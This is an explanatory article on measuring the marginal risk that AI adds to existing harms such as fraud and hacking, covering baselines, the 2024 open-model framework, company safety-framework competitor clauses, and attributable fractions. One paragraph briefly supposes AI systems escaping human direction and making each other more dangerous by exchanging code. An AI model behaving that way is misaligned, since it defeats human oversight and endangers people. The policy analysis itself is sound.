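# Measuring how much risk AI adds to harms that already exist

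## What marginal risk is and why counting AI cases does not measure it

Marginal risk is the expected harm that an AI system adds to the harm people would suffer without it. Researchers, regulators and AI companies use the idea for dangers older than modern AI, such as fraud, disinformation, hacking and attempts to build biological weapons. Thieves were stealing money over the telephone long before software could copy a voice, so a count of thefts that involve copied voices includes both those the software made possible and those that would have happened anyway.

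Other fields used the idea before it was applied to AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of nuclear energy and European transport, where the GAMAB principle (French for "globally at least as good") forbids a new system to be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The paper also argues that comparing risks is more practical than estimating total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good grounds for estimating the total, but a comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

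### Three questions about one telephone call

Suppose a man in his seventies falls for a common fraud. He gets a call from someone who sounds like his granddaughter, crying and asking for $5,000 for bail, and he sends it. The caller made the voice with an AI tool, from an online video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks written with the guidance of over 100 experts, describes real cases like this, in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one.

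The caller used AI, and a police report could record that. AI probably made a difference, since the man might have doubted a voice he did not know. It is much harder to tell whether removing AI would have prevented the loss, because that depends on what the caller would have done instead. The caller could have sobbed over a bad phone line and let the man guess the name. That might have worked, or it might have failed on him and worked on the next person on the list.

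Marginal risk depends on whether a harm would still have happened without the AI. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) apply it to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?" They add that the test alone includes a tremendous number of cases to which a model contributed only a little, so an analyst also has to say which kinds of causation count. One rule they suggest would include harm caused by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI.

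The counterfactual is what would have happened if the AI system had not been available. Nobody can observe it for a single call, so researchers can only estimate it, usually for groups of people, from records or experiments.

### The arithmetic

The comparison needs a baseline: the state of the world, real or imagined, with which one compares the world containing the AI system. Then

marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system available − expected harm under the baseline

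where expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. The formula also suggests an order of work. The modelling approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with the risk in the absence of language models, using historical rates and past incidents, and only then estimates what the models add.

Suppose that fraudsters call 1,000 older people in a city every year and always ask for $5,000. Without voice cloning, 20 people would pay. With cloning tools on the market, 25 pay, including the 20 who would have paid anyway, and 15 of the 25 heard a cloned voice. Expected harm is $125,000 a year with the tools (1,000 × 2.5% × $5,000) and $100,000 without them (1,000 × 2% × $5,000).

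| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | Total expected harm of a given kind, from all causes | $125,000 a year |
| Marginal risk | Expected harm with AI minus expected harm under the baseline | $25,000 a year |
| Risk ratio | Probability of the outcome with AI divided by its probability without AI | 2.5% ÷ 2% = 1.25 |
| AI-involved share | Proportion of harmful events in which someone used AI, whether or not it made a difference | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |
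| AI-attributable share | Proportion of harm that would not have occurred without AI | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |

Adding up the cloned-voice cases would give $75,000 of AI fraud, three times what cloning added, because 10 of the 15 people who heard a clone would have paid a caller who didn't use one.

A count of AI cases can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment. Victims who never suspect a cloned voice also can't report one. AI can add victims indirectly too. If software handles a gang's easy calls, the gang has more time to make calls in its own voices, and the extra victims of those calls aren't counted as AI cases because they never encounter AI.

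The city's figures are invented, so they carry no uncertainty, but real figures would. A researcher might find 25 payers among 1,000 people in a city with cloning tools and 20 among 1,000 in an otherwise identical city without them. Counts this small can differ by that much through chance alone. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated proportion of repeated studies, usually 95 percent. Here the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 8 fewer payers per thousand to about 18 more, so the data are consistent with both no added harm and $90,000 of it.

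### Ratios, differences and the word "marginal"

A large risk ratio can go with a small absolute difference. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year in a country and sharks killed 10, a doubling of shark deaths would give a ratio of 2 but add only 10 deaths. A 5 percent rise in heart-attack deaths would give a ratio of just 1.05 but add 5,000 deaths. Koessler and colleagues use the same two dangers to argue that analysts should express an increase in risk in absolute terms.

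Their paper also shows how easily a percentage increase in risk can be ambiguous. They imagine a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Suppose that acquiring the weapon would lead to an attack that killed a million people. If the 0.01 percent is an absolute rise in probability, or one chance in ten thousand, the company has accepted 100 expected deaths. If it is a relative rise on a baseline of one in a thousand, the company has accepted 0.1 expected deaths, a thousand times fewer.

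"Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A marginal risk can be small or large, unlike a "marginal improvement" in everyday English, which is a slight one. If a harm were impossible without AI, for example, expected harm under the baseline would be zero and the marginal risk would equal the absolute risk.

### The 2024 framework for open models

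The term "marginal risk" became established in AI policy through a debate about open foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, and its weights are the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and the developer cannot take it back. By early 2024, governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain were considering how to respond.

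*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. In its example, open language models can produce accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet. Two analysts can agree on both facts and still reach opposite conclusions if neither has stated what they are comparing open models with.

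Their framework, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it, their resources and their method. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm already occurs without open models?
3. Existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
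4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given that risk and those defences, what do open models add? If an email filter catches a fraudulent message whoever or whatever wrote it, perhaps little.
5. Ease of defence. Defenders will respond, sometimes with the same models, so the analyst has to consider how hard the new risk would be to counter.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, for instance how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will take them up.

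Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The main gap was evidence of marginal risk. By their scoring, four studies had none and two had some. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) is typical. It clearly explained how low-skilled criminals could plan the fraud and leave the writing to a language model. But it did not examine how well the protections in email services and operating systems already stop such messages, or whether a criminal could use an open model to get past them. A 2019 study of voice-cloning scams by Ovadya and Whittlestone handled assumptions better, but made little direct comparison with closed models or other technologies. The one complete analysis, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, concerned computer-generated child sexual abuse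 material. It measured a starting point, finding that less than 1 percent of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated.

When a study lacks a comparison, the marginal risk remains unknown, so these scores are not evidence that it was small. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot demonstrate an increase in risk on its own.

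Their own two trial assessments reached different results, and the second shows that a harm's long history does not prove AI adds little to it. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that hunts automatically for security flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers already had such tools, and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexually explicit images altered to show real people without their consent. The existing risk was already high, since people had long made such images with image editors, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models added to it because users could tune them to depict a particular person, non-experts could run the tuned models, and some models worked on a phone.

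The verdict on security flaws applies to the time it was made. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of malicious groups using AI in real cyberattacks.

The framework has limits that its authors acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of. Some critics reject the whole approach. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks the concept for justifying "unacceptable risk-taking".

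### How governments and companies took it up

Within months, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) built its July 2024 report on open models around the same comparison. Under the report's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must differ in magnitude between models with public weights and models without. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases, on top of the risk from models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall those models.

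This is much narrower than the harm AI adds to the world. It excludes a fraud that a closed chatbot could assist equally well, however many people lose money to it. The narrow definition suits NTIA's task of advising whether to restrict open weights in particular, but marginal risk that is low in NTIA's sense can still be high against a baseline without AI. NTIA also warned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

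The conditions are also hard to check. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and recommends that the government monitor the field and gather evidence. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concludes that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights. Commenters including Mozilla, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce had urged the agency to focus on marginal risk. Some, including GitHub, which hosts software and AI models, also argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify restrictions. That may have been right as policy, but it put the burden of proof on those who suspected harm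 when hardly anyone had measured marginal risk.

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk more broadly, as the extent to which deploying or releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk" beyond that posed by existing models or other technologies. They present it as one way to assess open models, but say it is complex to estimate and warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one. For example, ten releases that each add $3,000 to a city's fraud losses add $30,000 in total, though each increase might look acceptable alone.

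Many AI organisations now also assess risk as a difference from a baseline, though they do not all choose the same one, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Conventional safety management instead rates the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which advised developers to compare every open release with existing tools and closed models. Citing earlier work, it reported that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

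The public evidence on AI-enabled fraud is still largely a count of reported cases. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart from an OECD incident monitor in which monthly reports of harmful AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. Reports could rise because AI is creating new victims, because existing fraudsters have switched to AI, or because journalists now look for AI involvement. Bengio and colleagues do not use the chart to estimate added harm, and they write that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime are so limited that it is difficult to assess how much AI increases the overall risk.

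## Choosing the baseline

How much risk a model adds depends partly on what the analyst compares it with, so better records of AI-enabled crime would not be enough to measure it. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use for advanced AI: human performance on a task, the state of the world in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. An analyst could also choose today's internet without AI tools, or the open-weight models that anyone can already download.

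### One test result, five answers

Suppose a developer asks novices to break into a practice copy of a small company's network. Using the developer's new model with its safeguards switched off, 30 percent succeed within a week. Suppose also that 1,000 novices a year try this on real companies, that they succeed as often as the people in the test, and that each break-in costs the victim $100,000. If they all use the new model, expected harm is $30 million a year.

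| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Marginal risk a year | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | 4% | $26 million | What AI adds altogether, once this model is out |
| Today's internet, without AI tools | 6% | $24 million | What novices gain by using AI as well as the web |
| The developer's previous model | 24% | $6 million | What the upgrade adds |
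| A competitor's closed model | 28% | $2 million | What the model adds for people who could use the competitor's |
| The best open-weight model already released | 29% | $1 million | What the model adds for people who could download the open one |

The first two baselines differ because people have kept adding guides and hacking tools to the internet, some of them made with AI. The internet-only baseline is becoming harder to test, since people in a trial's control group may use AI without permission or come across it in a search engine.

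The right row depends on the decision. If every attacker could easily use the open-weight model, withholding the new one would prevent about $1 million of harm a year, so that figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to release it. A government deciding how much to spend on network security because of AI should care more about the $26 million.

Some baselines are also more stable than others. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but a competitor could strengthen its safeguards next week, and then the $2 million figure would be out of date. A company's previous model is a suitable baseline for a narrow question about an upgrade, as in the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Williams and colleagues cite. But if a company includes its own earlier releases in the baseline, each release makes the next model look safer. Koessler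 and colleagues point out that for many AI risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems at all, and if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors.

### How small increases accumulate

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts these options into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of safety policies found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

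They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises risk by no more than 10 percent above the level with existing models. If there are 100 break-ins a year at the start and each release adds the full 10 percent, the first release brings the number to 110, the second to 121 and the tenth to about 259. Every release complies with the rule, but the tenth adds about 24 break-ins where the first added 10, because the 10 percent applies to a larger number.

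A fixed baseline would limit the total increase in risk across successive releases. If the rule capped risk at 50 percent above the original level of 100, the fourth release would pass, at 146, and the fifth would fail, at 161. Under the 10 percent rule with a moving baseline, a company could not release a single model that raised risk by 46 percent, but it could reach the same level through four smaller releases.

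The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this gradual rise "risk creep". It also warns that a developer that keeps to a fixed historical baseline could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, if companies have better secured their networks since 2023, the success rate of novices that year overstates what novices could do today without AI. A better pre-AI baseline would be the present world with AI removed, but nobody can observe that world.

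Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. In the break-in example, a developer could publish both the $26 million and the $1 million figures. It would use the $1 million figure in its own release decision, and everyone else could see from the $26 million figure that the total was growing.

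### Baselines in company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains which dangerous capabilities it looks for and how it will respond to them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, when Williams and colleagues surveyed them for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

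Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception: it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

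Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy also defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose.

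Anthropic must disclose more if it relies on that argument. When it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it has to publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the risk report themselves. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

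The same policy also uses a nearly pre-AI baseline. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic says "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. So the company can measure a capability against a 2023 baseline and then defend a release by pointing to its current competitors.

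Google combines baselines similarly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds "relative to a baseline without generative AI". But once a model has crossed a threshold, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing its own is probably low. Google does not list this consideration for deploying models that could accelerate or automate AI research, though it may still compare their security with that of similar models.

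OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. Under the clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer has released a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The clause is therefore narrower than it sounds in Fortune (2025), which reported at the time that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with what the company called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation"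 of its approach to the most serious risks.

Meta's February 2025 framework used a much stricter test. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because each would be enough to cause the harm without the other. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, compared a model with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's test was whether a model gave material help beyond public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", which could include other AI models.

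In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared versions tuned for misuse in biology and cybersecurity with open-weight models from other developers and with o3, its own closed model. It concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. The tuned models also performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights. They are reasonable evidence of what the release added beyond the models already available, but a comparison with other AI models cannot show how much all of these models together added beyond what people could do with the internet alone.

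Tse and colleagues would compare an open model with the best closed models to decide how much scrutiny its release needs. A model that exceeded the closed ones would undergo the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One that only matched them would go through standard evaluations.

### When matching a weaker competitor adds risk

The companies' reasoning has some force. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict safeguard on one model costs money and may protect nobody. OpenAI writes that another developer's unprotected system would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument does not oblige a company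 to keep up with its competitors, and Anthropic's policy allows for a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

To use the argument honestly, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it usually can.

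1. The other model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.
2. The other model's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot detect all of them by using the model. Two developers can also achieve equal protection by different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.
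3. Weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same. The company needs to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, and then work out which protections it could relax, and by how much, without causing one.

In the first two steps, a company can make mistakes that favour weaker safeguards, by overrating its competitor's model or underrating the competitor's precautions. Commercial pressure also favours weaker safeguards. Companies sometimes test each other's models, which helps, but the frameworks Williams and colleagues surveyed did not explain how a company would carry out any of the three steps.

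The third step depends on how people come to harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues set three conditions for total risk to stay the same when two models are equally capable. Malicious users must know about the competitor's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely, since models with different strengths may be more useful together.

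The first two conditions can greatly change the marginal risk. If only 400 of the 1,000 novices know about the open-weight model and can get it running, the other 600 have to use the internet. The baseline is then 152 break-ins, with 116 by the first group (29 percent of 400) and 36 by the second (6 percent of 600). If the new model were famous, easy to use and unprotected, there would be 300 break-ins. Its marginal risk would be $14.8 million a year, almost fifteen times the figure in the table, although neither model had become more capable.

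Accidents differ because ordinary users do not seek out the least safe product. Someone who asks a chatbot for health advice probably uses the one already on their phone. If its developer weakens the safeguards, that person faces a new danger, however unsafe competing chatbots are. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that the harm from models that assist suicide attempts or worsen users' mental health probably grows with the number of people exposed.

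The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. If one model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same independent chance brings the total to almost 2 percent. The first model's existence doesn't make the second one safer. Escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues worry that the least responsible company would set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the other developer, but it could still weaken its safeguards as that company weakens its own. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raised a related concern, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.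 GovAI still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it would not keep.

### The transport rule and Krueger's objection

Regulators in other industries usually use comparisons to keep standards high. GAMAB, the European "at least as good" rule for transport, would allow a zero percent increase in the earlier calculation, so ten successive replacements could not raise the risk. It also uses a good system as its standard, whereas the competitor clauses apply when a competitor's safeguards are poor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

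GAMAB would not apply straightforwardly to AI, because new signalling equipment normally replaces the old, while a new AI model adds to those already available. Ten equally safe railways would have more accidents in total than one. A rule for AI might therefore need a limit on total risk as well as a standard for each model. European AI rules do not yet settle which comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to secure their own, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

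David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejects any use of marginal risk in AI policy. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers do occasionally reason about marginal risk, since one more laboratory may add relatively little danger if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

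Krueger also argues that dividing the risk among developers does not help much when the total is catastrophic. There are between three and ten leading AI developers. If together they created a 10 percent chance of human extinction, each developer's equal share would be between 1 and 3.3 percent, which hardly anyone would accept from a single company.

Equal shares are only a rough guide, as Krueger recognises, and the but-for calculation can make each company's contribution look even smaller. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is about 97 percent, and removing any one developer would lower it to about 94 percent. Each could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 3 percentage points, even though together they make the catastrophe almost certain. Courts have faced this problem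 before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

Krueger argues that developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that marginal risk obscures this option by treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger if companies include their competitors' expected future models in the baseline. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

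Koessler and colleagues still think marginal risk is usually the better basis for a threshold when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as rogue AI. Marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, and it shows what a single decision can change. Krueger's objection is much stronger for catastrophes that AI developers could create together, because the baseline then consists largely of the developers' own choices, which they could agree to change.

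Some developers go further and take their own absence as the baseline. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Such a company's marginal risk would be negative. Amodei reports that recruits told the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the practices. This is plausible evidence of influence, but Amodei also accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. Release tests cannot measure whether the good influence outweighs the acceleration, because that depends on what AI development would have looked like without Anthropic.

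## Calculating the share of harm attributable to AI

After choosing a baseline, an analyst can ask what share of the actual harm exceeds it. Epidemiologists do this for hazards such as tobacco. They compare people exposed to a hazard with people who are not, and calculate the fraction of disease that would not have occurred without it. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, Levin introduced these attributable fractions in 1953 and estimated that smoking accounted for between 56 and 92 percent of lung cancer.

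The same arithmetic works for fraud, with scam attempts in place of people and AI use in place of smoking. The baseline is a world in which criminals make the same attempts without AI.

### Two formulas and an example

Suppose criminals make 10,000 scam attempts in a year and use AI in 30 percent of them. Attempts succeed 2 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with it, which is 1.5 times as often.

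| | Attempts | Success rate | Successful scams | Successes if nobody used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 60 |
| Without AI | 7,000 | 2% | 140 | 140 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.3% | 230 | 200 |

AI is involved in 90 of the 230 successful scams, or 39 percent. But at the ordinary success rate, the 3,000 attempts involving AI would have produced 60 successes, so AI added 30. Those 30 are a third of the successful scams involving AI and about 13 percent of all successful scams.

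To get a general formula, call the success rate without AI r, and let RR be the risk ratio, here 1.5. AI attempts succeed at the rate r × RR and would otherwise have succeeded at the rate r. The added part, as a fraction of the AI successes, is (r × RR − r) ÷ (r × RR). The r cancels, which leaves

attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) / RR

or 0.5 ÷ 1.5, a third.

For all attempts together, let p be the proportion that use AI. The overall success rate is r(1 − p) + r × RR × p, which simplifies to r(1 + p(RR − 1)). Without AI it would be r. Subtracting r and dividing by the overall rate gives Levin's formula:

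attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With p at 0.3 and RR at 1.5, the share attributable to AI is 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13 percent. The 1.15 is the risk ratio for all attempts together, meaning there are 15 percent more successful scams than there would be without AI. The 30 additional scams are 15 percent of the 200 that would have succeeded without AI and 13 percent of the 230 that succeeded with it.

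Failed scams often leave no record, so an analyst may not know what proportion of attempts used AI. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives a version of the formula that uses the proportion of cases with the exposure instead. Here, the cases are successful scams and the exposure is AI use. Multiplying the share of successful scams that involved AI (39 percent) by the fraction of those attributable to AI (1/3) gives the same answer, 13 percent.

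The gap between involvement and attribution depends heavily on the risk ratio. If AI still features in 30 percent of attempts, the shares are:

| Risk ratio | AI-involved share | AI-attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% | −6% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 13% |
| 3 | 56% | 38% |
| 10 | 81% | 73% |

If 30 percent of scams use AI but AI has no effect on whether they succeed, 30 percent of successful scams will still involve AI, even though the attributable share is zero. The share of successful scams that involve AI comes close to the attributable share only when AI makes success many times more likely. A risk ratio below 1 would mean that AI made scams less likely to succeed, and the attributable share would be negative. In *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, Webster (2022) interprets a small negative fraction as cases prevented but warns that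 large negative fractions are meaningless.

The risk ratio is also uncertain. With 90 and 140 successes, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.16 to 1.95, so the attributable share could plausibly range from 4 to 22 percent.

The attributable share also depends on what counts as using AI. Suppose the 3,000 attempts all involved cloned voices, and that criminals used machine translation in another 2,000. The translated scams succeeded 2.5 percent of the time and the remaining 5,000 succeeded 1.8 percent of the time. If translation counts as AI, the AI-involved share rises from 39 to 61 percent and the attributable share from 13 to 22 percent, even though the scams are the same. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) gives an extreme example, in which a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could attribute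 100 percent of cases to it.

### What the formulas hold fixed

The 13 percent figure is correct only if the number of attempts would be the same without AI. That is a strong assumption, because AI can make attempts cheaper. If 1,000 of the 3,000 AI attempts would never have happened otherwise, the world without AI has 9,000 attempts and 180 successes, so AI has added 50 scams and its share is 22 percent. The 13 percent figure can also be too high. If preparing cloned voices takes time that criminals would have spent making 1,000 more ordinary calls, the world without AI has 220 successes and AI's share is 4 percent.

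The calculation also treats every successful scam as equally harmful. Suppose AI doubles the loss per victim from $5,000 to $10,000. Total losses are then $1.6 million, compared with $1 million without AI, so 38 percent of the money lost is attributable to AI, but still 13 percent of the scams.

The risk ratio also varies with the conditions in which the technology is used. Greenland and Robins warn against treating such measures as biological constants, because the effect of one cause depends on how common the causes that act with it are. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause severe mental disability only when the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population on a low-phenylalanine diet, the fraction attributable to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, a cloned voice would add little risk where every family had agreed on a password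 for emergencies, so an analyst cannot safely apply a ratio from one country to another.

Levine argues that the common reading of an attributable fraction, as the amount of harm a policy could prevent, makes sense only if someone can name an intervention that would lower the risk among the exposed to that of the unexposed and change nothing else. For example, persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect mortality differently from mass liposuction, even if both reduced obesity equally, and a fraction calculated from death records need not match either effect. "Removing AI" is as vague an intervention as "reducing obesity." If one company made its voice-cloning tool refuse suspicious requests, criminals might move to a rival's tool and fraud might hardly fall. Better checks at banks could prevent many more than 30 scams without removing any AI.

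### When skilled criminals adopt AI first

A risk ratio of 1.5 does not by itself show that AI helps, because the criminals who use it may have been better at fraud to begin with. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, and creates or distorts the association between them.

Suppose skilled criminals succeed 4 percent of the time and unskilled ones 1.5 percent, and AI changes neither rate. Suppose also that the skilled ones start using AI sooner.

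| | Attempts with AI | Successes | Attempts without AI | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (4%) | 1,800 | 72 | 1,400 | 56 |
| Unskilled (1.5%) | 1,200 | 18 | 5,600 | 84 |
| All | 3,000 | 90 | 7,000 | 140 |

The totals are the same as in the original example. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would attribute 13 percent of successful scams to AI, but the true figure is zero.

Confounding can also hide an effect. If only novices use AI, and it doubles their success rate from 1 to 2 percent, they may succeed only as often as experienced criminals do without it. The risk ratio is then 1 and the formula gives zero, although half of the novices' successes depend on AI. This is quite plausible for fraud, since people who cannot write a convincing message have the most to gain from using AI.

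The remedy is to compare like with like. Webster uses a standard adjustment from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect:

P(success if everyone used AI) = sum over skill levels of P(success | AI, skill) × P(skill)

Skilled criminals make 32 percent of the attempts in the table. If everyone used AI, the success rate would be 0.32 × 4% + 0.68 × 1.5%, or 2.3 percent. It would be the same if nobody used AI, so the adjusted ratio is 1 and the false effect disappears. Webster applied this approach to smoking, body mass index and 226 diseases in UK Biobank, a health study with nearly 500,000 participants. The approach depends on having the right causal diagram and measuring the confounders. Medical researchers can ask volunteers about their education and income, but fraud investigators often don't know who made the call.

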